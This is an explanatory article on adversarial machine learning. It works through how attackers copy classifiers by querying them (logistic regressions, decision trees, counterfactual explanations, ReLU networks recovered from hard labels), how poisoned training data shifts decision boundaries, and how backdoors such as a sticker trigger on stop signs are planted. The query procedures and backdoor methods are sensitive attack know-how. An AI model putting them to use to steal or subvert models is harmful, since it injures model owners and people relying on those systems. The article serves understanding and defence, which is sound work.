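# Adversarial attacks on machine learning: reconstructing decision boundaries, poisoning training data and planting backdoors

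## What a decision boundary is and what an attacker can see or change

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns from data. For example, a car may use an image classifier, a program that identifies the type of road sign in a picture. In model extraction, an attacker sends the classifier many pictures and uses the answers to work out where its answer changes from one type of sign to another. In data poisoning, an attacker slips altered pictures into the manufacturer's training data, causing the trained classifier to make mistakes. In a backdoor attack, an attacker trains the classifier to follow a hidden rule and later triggers that rule by putting up a sign with a particular mark.

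An adversarial example is a related attack that changes only the picture, not the classifier. From the roadside, it can look identical to a backdoor. Explaining the difference requires a few terms, starting with the decision boundary, which is the surface that separates one of the classifier's answers from another.

### Points, scores and labels

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format used in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, gives 784 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and a small change to a pixel moves the point a small distance.

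*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a neural network as a function F with parameters Θ that maps an input x, a list of N numbers, to M scores, one for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. In the paper, these scores are probabilities, which the network computes from raw numbers called logits. Some services return the scores to anyone who sends a picture, while others return only the winning class, called a hard label.

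The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's answer changes from one class to another. With many classes, it lies where the two highest scores are equal.

Two dimensions are enough to show this. Take a model with two inputs, x1 and x2, and a single score:

s = 0.75·x1 + x2 − 3

The model outputs "positive" when s > 0 and "negative" otherwise. Its decision boundary is the set of points where s = 0, a straight line through (4, 0) and (0, 3). The factors 0.75 and 1 are the model's weights, and −3 is its bias. A common way to turn s into a probability of "positive" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which equals one half on the line. The distance from any point to the line is the absolute value of s divided by 1.25, since √(0.75² + 1²) = 1.25.

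| Input | Raw score s | Probability of "positive" | Hard label | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1.25 | 0.22 | negative | 1.0 |
| (2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.62 | positive | 0.4 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 0.98 | positive | 3.2 |

An attacker who sees the scores can tell immediately that (4, 4) lies much further from the boundary than (2, 2). Both points get the same hard label, so an attacker who sees only labels has to send more queries (inputs sent to the model whose answers the attacker sees) to find out which point is closer.

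### How training places the boundary

Training determines where the decision boundary lies. The developers collect examples with known labels and choose a loss function, a formula that measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. Training is then a search for the parameters that minimise the total loss over all the examples. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, with training inputs x_i and labels z_i, this total is the sum of L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i) over all i.

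Finding the best parameters directly is generally intractable, so developers improve them gradually, usually by gradient descent. The training program computes how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

Suppose the training data for the two-input model include the point (3, 0) with the label "positive". The model gives this point s = −0.75 and p = 0.32, so it classifies the point wrongly. A standard loss for a positive example is −ln p, here 1.14. Gradient descent on this loss raises each weight in proportion to (1 − p) times its input, and raises the bias in proportion to 1 − p. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.68 × 3, or about 0.20, from 0.75 to 0.95. The second weight stays at 1 because x2 is zero, and the bias moves from −3 to −2.93. The loss on this example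 drops to 0.73, and the line now meets the horizontal axis near 3.07 instead of at 4. In real training, a very large number of examples push the parameters in different directions, so a single example rarely has such a visible effect. But the mechanism is the same, so an attacker who controls the training data can control the boundary.

Developers usually check the trained model on a validation set, which is a set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. This shows how the model performs on those examples and similar inputs, but reveals little about how it responds to other kinds of input.

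A single weighted sum can only produce a straight boundary, so neural networks use neurons to bend it. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, z, and outputs max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Adding one such neuron, max(0, x1 − 2), to the score of the two-input model with its original weights puts a corner in the boundary at (2, 1.5), where the neuron switches on. When x1 is at most 2, the neuron contributes nothing and the boundary is the old line. Beyond that, the score becomes 1.75·x1 + x2 − 5, so the boundary falls more steeply and meets the horizontal axis near 2.86. The digit classifier in *BadNets* has 512 ReLU neurons in one layer alone. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of many flat pieces, and the corners between them carry information about individual neurons.

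### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can reach

We can describe an attacker by their goal, their access and when they attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the official vocabulary for these in a taxonomy of attacks and a glossary.

An attacker may want to copy a model, evade it, degrade it or control it. For models that classify or predict, Vassilev and colleagues group these goals into three categories. Copying falls under privacy compromise, which traditional computer security would call a breach of confidentiality. Degrading a model until other people can no longer rely on it is an availability breakdown. Evasion and control are both integrity violations, in which the attacker forces the model to produce outputs that serve the attacker. This last category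 is rather coarse, since it groups evasion, which leaves the model intact, with backdoors, which alter it. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control the model's parameters, the inputs it receives after training, the source code of the learning algorithm, or part of the training data. An attacker may also have only query access, and receive either scores or hard labels in response. The sixth capability, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can alter training examples but somebody else assigns their labels.

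What an attacker knows about a system is separate from what they can change. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers to queries, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case, but black-box attacks are more practical.

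The moment is either the training stage or the deployment stage, when the finished model meets new inputs.

| Attack | Goal | NIST objective | Access the attacker needs | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | copy | privacy compromise | queries | after training |
| Adversarial example | evade | integrity violation | control of an input, plus queries or knowledge of a model | after training |
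| Availability poisoning | degrade | availability breakdown | part of the training data | during training |
| Backdoor | control | integrity violation | training data, source code or weights, and later an input | both |

An attacker who has copied a model has something close to white-box knowledge of it, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that extraction is often a step towards another attack. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed stickers for road signs. They assumed full access to the classifier's weights, partly because they thought an attacker could extract a close approximation from a vehicle.

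*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) presents a more formal scheme, written with language models in mind. It represents an attacker as a set of up to four capabilities: seeing the model, injecting data while it learns, injecting context when it answers, and sending black-box queries. The attacker uses these capabilities in a game and wins if the model's result fails a test of being correct, useful and harmless. Trivial wins do not count, such as training a model to answer that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. The games leave out grey-box attackers, which is a real limitation because attackers often have partial knowledge of a model.

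The two schemes seem to disagree about backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues call them the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, whereas Villa and colleagues classify them as attacks on the learning phase. They differ because the attacker in the game always chooses the final prompt, and so can always present the trigger, the pattern or phrase that activates the backdoor. That assumption is fair for a public chatbot but less natural for a car, because somebody has to put a sign bearing the trigger by the road.

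### One misread stop sign

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it as "speed limit". This could be an adversarial example, the effect of poisoning, or a backdoor. The photograph alone is not enough to tell which, because that depends on what happened in training.

In the definition that Eykholt and colleagues use, an attacker leaves a trained classifier f unchanged and alters an input x whose correct label is y. The altered input x′ is an adversarial example if it is close to x by some measure of distance and f(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, f(x′) must equal a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

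In the two-input model, the same error can arise in different ways. Here "positive" stands for "stop", and the clean sign is the point (2, 2), with a score of 0.5.

- An adversarial example moves the point. A shift of 0.5 to (1.7, 1.6) gives a score of −0.125, and the answer becomes "negative". The line stays where it was.
- Poisoning moves the line. If tainted training data push the bias from −3 to −3.6, the point (2, 2) has a score of −0.1 with no sticker on the sign at all.
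- A backdoor adds a rule. Give the model a third input t, equal to 1 if the sticker is present and 0 if it is absent, and let training add the term −10·t to the score. Every sign without the sticker keeps its old score. The stop sign with the sticker gets −9.5.

Researchers have tested the first and last of these in experiments. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and showed it to a classifier they had trained without tampering. The classifier returned their target label, a 45 mph speed limit, in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. They counted an image as a success only if the classifier had correctly labelled the clean sign at the same distance and angle, which excludes errors it would have made without the stickers. They cropped the sign out of each image themselves, so the result applies to the classifier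 and not to a complete driving system.

Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, into photographs of road signs and compared how two networks labelled stop signs with and without it. The network trained on clean data labelled 87.8% of clean stop signs correctly and 81.3% of those with the square. The second network, trained on data that paired the square with wrong labels, also reached 87.8% on clean stop signs but only 0.8% on those with the square. The square was the same in both tests, so the second network's much larger drop must come from its training. The first network's drop of 6.5 points shows that a sticker can also cause errors without an attacker.

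The official glossary by Vassilev and colleagues defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave at deployment. Taken literally, that includes a stop sign with a backdoor trigger on it, so the definition needs the further condition that nobody has tampered with the model. Gu and colleagues make this distinction, regarding adversarial inputs as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with and a backdoor as something an attacker puts in. Poisoning and backdoors overlap, because poisoning training data is one common way to plant a backdoor.

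An investigator could begin by peeling off the sticker. If the classifier still returns "speed limit", the sticker was not the cause, and poisoning or an ordinary error becomes the more likely explanation. If it returns "stop", an adversarial example and a backdoor both remain possible. The investigator could then show the stickered sign to a network of the same design, trained on data known to be clean. If that network also misreads the sign, the sticker is probably an adversarial example, since stickers computed against one model often work on another. If it reads the sign correctly, a backdoor is more likely but not certain, because such transfer sometimes fails. Customers who outsource training, as in the scenario Gu and colleagues considered, will seldom have a second network for this comparison, because they wanted to avoid the cost of training even one.

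## Finding the boundary of a simple model by asking it questions

The two-input model with the score s = 0.75·x1 + x2 − 3 has three parameters, two weights and a bias. An attacker who sees the model's probabilities can work out all three from three queries. With only hard labels, the attacker needs about two dozen queries to find the decision boundary and still cannot tell how large the parameters are.

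### From probabilities to parameters

Solving the model's probability formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), for s gives s = ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. An attacker who sees p can therefore compute the score s. Because the score is a weighted sum of inputs the attacker chose, plus a bias, each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w1 and w2 and bias b.

| Query | Probability | Log-odds | Equation | Probability to two decimals | Log-odds after rounding |
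|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.0474 | −3 | b = −3 | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| (1, 0) | 0.0953 | −2.25 | w1 + b = −2.25 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1192 | −2 | w2 + b = −2 | 0.12 | −1.99 |

The first equation gives the bias, and subtracting it from the other two gives w1 = 0.75 and w2 = 1. A model with d inputs has d + 1 parameters, so recovering them takes d + 1 queries. The queried points must not all lie on one line (or, with more inputs, on one plane or hyperplane), because at least one equation would then follow from the others.

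The method works on any logistic regression, the standard name for a linear model with this probability formula. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used it to copy logistic regressions they had trained on various public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy gave the same label as the original on every input they tested. The number of queries did not depend on the size of the training set. Even if a company had spent heavily to collect millions of training examples, an attacker could copy the resulting model for less than ten cents in query fees at Google's prices at the time.

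They also attacked models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service. Extracting a classifier for handwritten digits, with 64 inputs and ten classes, took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The attack needed 65 queries per class because each class has 64 weights and a bias. Extracting a model that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. That total includes the queries used to find the edges of the bins into which Amazon sorted numeric inputs before the model received them.

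One possible defence is to round the probabilities. With the rounded values in the table, the attacker computes weights of 0.747 and 0.952 and a bias of −2.944. The recovered boundary crosses the axes at 3.94 and 3.09, compared with 4 and 3 for the true boundary. Over the square between (0, 0) and (4, 4), the copy's fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the original, is about 99%.

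An attacker can reduce the effect of rounding by querying points close to the boundary. A rounding error of 0.005 shifts the log-odds by about 0.1 when p is near 0.05, but by only 0.02 when p is near one half. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on models with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimal places, the precision one commercial service already used, had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels.

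### From hard labels to a line

If the service returns only labels, the attacker has no equations to solve but can still search for the boundary. Suppose the attacker knows that (1, 1) is negative and (9, 1) is positive. The boundary must cross the segment between them, which is 8 units long. The midpoint (5, 1) is positive, so the crossing lies in the left half. The attacker keeps querying the midpoint of the remaining interval: (3, 1) is positive, (2, 1) is negative, (2.5, 1) is negative and (2.75, 1) is positive. After these five queries, the attacker knows that the crossing is between 2.5 and 2.75. Ten queries narrow it to an interval of width 8/1024, or 1/128, containing the true value of 2.67.

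This is a binary search. Each query halves the remaining interval, so locating the crossing to within a millionth takes only 23 queries. A second search, upwards from (1, 1) to (1, 9), finds a crossing at (1, 2.25). The line through the two crossings is the decision boundary, and the total is 23 queries, including the three endpoints. With d inputs, the attacker needs d crossings.

No number of hard-label queries can reveal the scale of the parameters, because the labels depend only on the sign of the score. Doubling all three parameters gives the score 1.5·x1 + 2·x2 − 6, which is positive at the same points as the original, so both models return the same label for every input. Their probabilities differ: the original gives (2, 2) a probability of 0.62 and the doubled model gives it 0.73. This difference matters to an attacker who wants the model's probabilities, for example to price loans,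 but not to one who only wants to predict or change its decisions.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) develops a search of this kind for changing a classifier's decisions. The attacker is a spammer who can send test messages to an account behind a spam filter. The spammer has an ideal message that sells the product best, and every change makes it less effective. The spammer tries to find the most effective version that the filter lets through, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A full copy of the filter would make this possible, but the spammer doesn't need one.

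For a linear filter with continuous inputs, the algorithm starts with one blocked message and one accepted message. It changes the first into the second, one input at a time, until the label flips. The last input changed must have a nonzero weight, and because the scale is arbitrary, the algorithm sets this weight to 1 or −1. It then finds a point almost on the boundary, moves one unit away along that input, and measures how much each other input must change to flip the label back. In the two-input model, changing x2 by 0.75 units undoes a one-unit change in x1, so the second weight is 1/0.75, or 1.33 times the first. Once the spammer has the weights, the lowest-cost disguise is to change only the input with the highest ratio of weight to cost.

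Real spam filters mostly record whether a word is present, so an attacker can't find the boundary by gradually adjusting a value. Lowd and Meek proved that with such yes-or-no inputs, even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. But a spammer who wants to change as few words as possible can find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The algorithm starts from an accepted message and compares it with the original spam. It then repeatedly undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the filter accepts the result.

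They tested it on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the runs that found a first word that mattered, the disguise changed at most 17% more words than the minimum, and in the worst case 50% more. But with a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median run took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. Restricting the spammer to the 1,000 most common words cut this to 25,000 and 10,000. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the spammer never found a first word that mattered.

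Models with continuous inputs are much harder to defend. When Tramèr and colleagues ran Lowd and Meek's method against their logistic regressions, it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, this comes to about a dollar. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes extraction slower but not expensive. The method fails when there are more than two classes, so attackers then usually train a substitute model on the target model's answers.

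### Reading a decision tree leaf by leaf

A decision tree sends each input through a series of tests on single features, such as whether a size is above 40, until it reaches a leaf with a label and a confidence value. Its boundary consists of steps parallel to the axes. The confidence is constant within a leaf, so it gives no equation to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead used it to tell leaves apart, since two inputs with different confidence values must have reached different leaves.

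In a small example, an object of size 50 and colour red lands in one leaf of a decision tree, while sizes 0 and 100 land in two others. A binary search over size shows that the first leaf covers sizes from 40 to 60, and trying the other colours shows which lead to other leaves. The attacker then repeats the procedure from an input in each newly found leaf until no new leaves turn up.

BigML, a service that let owners charge for access to their trees, made this easier by accepting queries with features left blank. When a test needed a missing feature, the service returned the values stored at that point in the tree, so the attacker could read the tree from the top down. A credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves took 1,722 queries with complete inputs and 1,150 with blanks. A larger tree, built from a survey about steak, took 4,013 queries.

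Rounding is a better defence here than it is for linear models. Two leaves with the same label and the same rounded confidence look identical to the attacker, who can then miss the split between them. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack on four of the six classification trees in the experiments. It had no effect on trees that predict a number, such as a price, because that number already identifies the leaf.

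### Explanations that report the boundary

Binary search uses most of its queries to get close to the boundary. Some services now return a point on the boundary when they give a counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) gives the example of a bank that rejects a mortgage application and advises the applicant to raise their salary by 500 and their credit score by 100. For an input x, the explanation is the nearest input c that the model puts in another class, which in this example is the nearest application the bank would have accepted.

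In the two-input model, let "negative" mean a rejected application. For an applicant at (1, 1), the nearest acceptable point by straight-line distance is (1.6, 1.8), which is 1 unit away. The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, so the step (0.6, 0.8) has the same direction as the weights (0.75, 1). Since the boundary passes through (1.6, 1.8), its equation is 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2 = 2.4, and multiplying by 1.25 gives the original line. One explanation is therefore enough to recover the entire boundary, and the same would be true with a thousand inputs.

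*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proved this for every distance measure that has a gradient everywhere except at zero. If the service instead measures distance by adding up the sizes of the changes in each input, the nearest acceptable point to (1, 1) is (1, 2.25), because changing x2 alone gives the shortest distance. This point is still on the boundary, but it no longer gives the boundary's slope. For distances of this kind, the paper's algorithm uses d + 1 explanations.

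They also considered robust counterfactuals, which lie a fixed margin inside the accepted region so that small changes do not undo them. The attacker then needs to know the margin and the original decision for each input, which doubles the number of queries to d + 1 for explanations and d + 1 for ordinary decisions. This probably adds little protection in practice, because a rejected applicant already knows the decision. The proofs assume that features are continuous, that any of them can change, and that explanations are exactly optimal. Real services often violate all three assumptions.

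An attacker can learn even from the labels of points they did not choose. If (1, 1) is negative and (2, 2) is positive, then (0, 0) must be negative, because a straight boundary can cross the line through these points only once. Otto and colleagues give a general test for whether past answers determine the label of a new point. Standard optimisation software can run this test.

A single explanation reveals less about a model with a more complicated boundary. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to exactly reconstruct decision trees, random forests and other ensembles that combine the outputs of many trees. Any such ensemble is equivalent to a single, possibly very large, tree. The algorithm starts with a box that contains every possible input. It asks for the label of the box's centre and for the nearest point in the box with a different label. In the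 paper's example, the box is a unit square with centre (0.5, 0.5), and the nearest such point is (0.5, 0.4), so the algorithm cuts the square at x2 = 0.4 and treats each part as a new box. If a box contains no point with a different label, the whole box has the label of its centre. The copy is complete when no boxes remain to be checked.

In the worst case, the method needs at most twice the product of all the (s_i + 1), minus 1, queries, where s_i is the number of distinct thresholds for feature i. This bound is 7 queries for two features with one threshold each, and about 2.1 million for ten features with three thresholds each. In the second case, an attacker who already knew the tree and only wanted to confirm it could need as few as 31 queries, one more than the total number of thresholds. Khouna and colleagues proved that no method that just keeps dividing the space in this way can have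 a better worst-case ratio between the queries needed to reconstruct a tree and those needed to confirm it.

Typical cases needed far fewer queries. Forests of 100 trees, with about 6,900 nodes on average, took about 130 queries to copy perfectly. The forests were trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, which has only five features here, three of them yes-or-no. Many of the trees were therefore redundant, and a forest trained on richer data could be much harder to copy. For single trees, the attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the leaf-by-leaf method, but its advantage shrank for large trees with more than 40 features.

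The algorithm also depends on a service that searches for explanations inside a box the attacker chooses. A lender might offer something similar so that applicants can exclude changes they cannot make.

### Explaining decisions and protecting the model

The case for giving explanations is that people should be able to understand and respond to decisions that affect them. Khouna and colleagues point to applicants who were refused credit and need to know what to change, and to the transparency requirements in Article 13 of the EU's AI Act. In banking, regulators' emphasis on explainability favours linear models, as Otto and colleagues note, but a single explanation can expose a linear model completely.

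Model owners have reasons for secrecy too. A copy lets customers avoid paying for queries, may reveal something about the people in the training data, and helps fraudsters prepare inputs that the model will accept. The concern about fraud is weaker for some decisions than others. An applicant who responds to an explanation by actually raising their salary is using it as intended, whereas one who invents a higher salary is exploiting it.

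Researchers have disagreed about how much a counterfactual explanation reveals about a model. According to Wang and colleagues, some hold that it does not expose the model's internal logic, because it describes only a few dependencies around one input. That is a fair description for a large tree, where an explanation typically reveals a single threshold, but not for a linear model when distance is measured in a straight line.

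The choice of distance measure can ease the conflict. Measuring distance by adding up the changes in each input tends to produce advice about one thing, such as salary, which is easier to follow than small adjustments to everything. Copying a linear model with 20 inputs then takes 21 explanations instead of one. That is a significant obstacle if each applicant receives one letter, but not if the lender runs a website where anyone can try out imaginary applications.

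Khouna and colleagues suggest that such services limit the rate of queries, restrict the regions that users can explore, and audit queries for suspicious patterns. Honest applicants need few explanations, so a limit would affect them little. It would be less effective against groups that pool their answers, and some of those groups may only want to know their chances before they apply.

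## Recovering a neural network from its labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can recover the weights of a linear model up to scale. The same is true of a ReLU network under certain conditions, but its boundary consists of many flat pieces, and the search takes billions of queries instead of dozens.

### Why each bend marks a neuron

As long as no neuron switches on or off, each score in a ReLU network is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant, so the decision boundary is flat. When a neuron switches, the weights change and the decision boundary usually bends. A point on this bend is called an intersection point, or a dual point in some papers. It lies on both the decision boundary and the neuron's activation boundary, the surface where the weighted sum inside the neuron is zero.

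Take a network with two inputs, one neuron and three classes, A, B and C, with these scores:

a = x2 − 1 + ReLU(x1 − 2)

b = 0

c = −x2 − 1 + ReLU(x1 − 2)

| | Boundary between A and B | Boundary between B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron off (x1 below 2) | x2 = 1 | x2 = −1 |
| Neuron on (x1 from 2 to 3) | x2 = 3 − x1 | x2 = x1 − 3 |

Suppose an attacker has found two points on the boundary between A and B, (0, 1) and (1, 1). The line through them is x2 = 1. At x1 = 2.5, points just above and just below this line both get the label A, so the boundary must have changed direction. Two more binary searches find the boundary at (2.4, 0.6) and (2.8, 0.2), on the line x1 + x2 = 3. The two lines intersect at (2, 1). Finding the flat pieces of the boundary on either side was enough to locate this point without querying it.

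The attacker needs a second intersection point, because any line through (2, 1) could be the neuron's activation boundary. The boundary between B and C bends at (2, −1), and the line through both points is x1 = 2. This is where x1 − 2, the sum inside the neuron, equals zero. The attacker now knows that the neuron's weights are 1 and 0 and its bias is −2, up to a common factor. All three scores are equal at another corner, (3, 0). The attacker can tell that this corner does not mark a neuron because all three labels occur around it.

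The size of the common factor does not matter. Doubling a neuron's weights and bias, and halving the weights that the next layer applies to its output, leaves the network's answers unchanged. The sign of the factor is harder to deal with, because the line x1 = 2 does not show on which side the neuron is on. For any number z, ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), so the first score can also be written as

a = x1 + x2 − 3 + ReLU(2 − x1)

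and the third as c = x1 − x2 − 3 + ReLU(2 − x1). The neuron is now on when x1 is below 2, yet all the scores are the same as before. The example allows both versions because its scores include the inputs directly, which leaves room for the extra z. In a standard network, each layer receives only the outputs of the layer before it, so there is usually no place for the extra term and only one sign is correct.

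### From bends to weights

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) turned this geometry into an attack on networks with many layers. They presented it at Eurocrypt 2025, a cryptography conference, because the problem resembles breaking a block cipher. A block cipher alternates linear steps, which involve a secret key, with fixed nonlinear ones, and a ReLU network alternates weighted sums, whose weights are secret, with the publicly known ReLU function. In both cases, the attacker chooses inputs and studies how small differences between them affect the output. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) point out that cipher designers make sure even a one-bit change disturbs many nonlinear components, whereas a ReLU network responds to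 a small enough change in a purely linear way, which is a large part of why the attack is feasible.

The attacker begins with two random inputs that get different labels and uses binary search to find a boundary point between them. The attacker then takes a small step in a random direction and searches again to find a second boundary point nearby. The attacker follows the line through the two points until the boundary bends away from it, then finds the boundary again beyond the bend.

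The attacker also needs the normal to the flat piece on each side of the bend, meaning the direction at right angles to that piece. To measure a normal, the attacker moves a tiny distance along one input and searches for the change in a second input that leads back to the boundary. The two distances give the ratio between two components of the normal, and repeating this for the other inputs gives the rest. For an image with 3,072 numbers, this takes about 3,000 binary searches on each side of every bend.

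The attacker next groups the bends by neuron. With three inputs, the flat pieces are parts of planes, and two pieces meet in a crease, which is a line. The neuron's activation boundary is also a plane, and all the neuron's creases lie in it. Creases from two different neurons almost never lie in a common plane, so the attacker can compare creases in pairs and keep the pairs that do. Two creases in different directions then determine the plane, and the plane's normal gives the neuron's weights up to a factor. With 3,072 inputs, the creases have 3,070 dimensions and the activation boundary has 3,071, and the test works the same way. The papers call the result the neuron's signature, meaning its weights without their sign.

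This works directly only for the first layer, because a second-layer neuron's activation boundary bends wherever a first-layer neuron switches on or off. But once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can compute its outputs for any input and use them as new coordinates. The second-layer neuron's activation boundary is flat in these coordinates, so the attacker can repeat the procedure one layer at a time. Each intersection point provides information only about weights attached to neurons that are active at that point, so the attacker needs several varied points for each neuron in the deeper layers.

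Before moving to the next layer, the attacker must determine the signs. Carlini and colleagues do this by walking along the boundary in both directions from an intersection point and measuring the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. Suppose a small step changes the sum inside the target neuron by ε. In a layer of d neurons, it changes the sum inside each of the others by roughly ε/√d, for a combined change of about ε. When the target neuron is off, its own change has no effect, so the layer's output changes by about ε. When it is on, the output changes by about √(ε² + ε²), or 1.4ε. Later neurons therefore tend to reach their switching points sooner on the "on" side. In practice, the ratio was about 1.2.

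A single walk can easily give the wrong answer, so the attacker takes a majority vote over many intersection points. To keep the chance of error below α, the attacker needs at least ln(1/α)/(2δ²) votes, where δ is the majority's margin over one half. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 100 votes if 65% of them agree and about 920 if only 55% do.

### Nearly a million parameters, with inside help

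Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. The network had 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. Recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with additional GPUs, and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours. The weights were usually accurate to 18 bits or more. All 832 signs were correct, although 13 neurons needed a second run. The only previous hard-label attack had worked on networks with at most four neurons. It tried every combination of signs, so a layer of 256 neurons would have required about 2^256 attempts.

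An outsider could not have achieved these times, because the experiment relied on several shortcuts:

- Carlini and colleagues attacked each layer as if they had already recovered all earlier layers perfectly, so errors could not build up from one layer to the next.
- They left out the time needed to group the intersection points. They had checked that the grouping test worked, but estimated that comparing a million points in pairs would take weeks.
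- They computed the normals from the network's own parameters instead of measuring them with queries.
- The 8.5 hours for the signs cover only the walks and votes, with the intersection points and normals already given.

The experiment is good evidence that the boundary's shape contains enough information to determine the parameters, but it gives little indication of how hard that information would be to collect. Carlini and colleagues called the experiment a proof of concept and left a complete attack from outside to future work.

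The network was also a weak classifier, with 52% accuracy on new images. That is normal for CIFAR-10 when every neuron is connected to the whole previous layer, but the best image classifiers the paper cites reach 99.5%.

### Neurons that almost never switch

Carlini and colleagues describe the attack as polynomial, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size. This assumes the attacker can find intersection points for every neuron. Ito and colleagues argue that the assumption becomes unrealistic as networks get deeper, because some neurons are on for almost every input ("persistent" neurons) and others are off for almost every input ("dead" neurons).

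They trained networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons each on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of pictures of clothing, and then fed them random inputs. The lowest probability of being on among the neurons in a layer fell exponentially with depth, and so did the lowest probability of being off.

A neuron that rarely switches between on and off produces few intersection points. If a neuron is on for a share p of inputs, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). In a search over a million intersection points, the number belonging to each neuron was roughly proportional to this probability. A neuron that is off for one input in a million would therefore turn up about 250,000 times less often than one that is on half the time.

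An attacker can leave out dead neurons with little harm. Leaving out a persistent neuron distorts everything that follows, because it contributes to the next layer on every input. Ito and colleagues measured this effect by withholding one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and trying to recover neurons in the tenth. The error fell at first as they collected more intersection points, then levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but this doesn't help an attacker who cannot choose the target's width.

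Their solution, cross-layer extraction, works because the ReLU in a persistent neuron never has any effect. The neuron just outputs a weighted sum, which the attacker can treat as part of the next layer. Suppose a persistent neuron outputs h = z1 + 2·z2 + 5, where z1 and z2 are outputs of the previous layer. A neuron in the next layer switches when 3h − u = 0, where u is the output of another neuron that the attacker has already recovered. Substituting for h gives the activation boundary 3·z1 + 6·z2 − u + 15 = 0. The ratio 3 to 6 gives the persistent neuron's weights, 1 and 2, up to a factor, so the attacker can recover them without seeing that neuron switch.

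When a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker recovers only mixtures of their weights. These mixtures are enough to reproduce the neurons' combined effect, as long as the copy leaves out their ReLUs. In tests on networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer, the recovered mixtures matched the true weights almost perfectly.

A copy made by cross-layer extraction matches the original network only while the persistent neurons stay on and the dead ones stay off. If there are n persistent neurons and m dead ones, and each changes state with probability at most ε, the copy is guaranteed to match the original on at least a share 1 − (n + m)ε of inputs. This guarantee applies to the kind of inputs the attacker sampled, which in these experiments were random noise. A neuron that never changes state on noise might still do so on photographs.

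### An attack from start to finish

By September 2026, the only demonstration of a complete hard-label attack on a network with several hidden layers was one that Carlini and colleagues had added to a later version of their paper. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) explains that the target network's design made this attack easier than it looks. The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Instead of training it, its designers chose weight vectors at right angles to each other and biases that kept each neuron on for about half the inputs. In a network like this, the attacker can find points where all the earlier neurons are on, which makes the signs easy to recover.

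Ito and colleagues replaced the walks along the boundary with a calculation that needs no further queries. It compares the normals on the two sides of an intersection point. On the side where the target neuron is on, its weights contribute to the normal, so the normal there tends to be closer to the direction of those weights or to the opposite direction.

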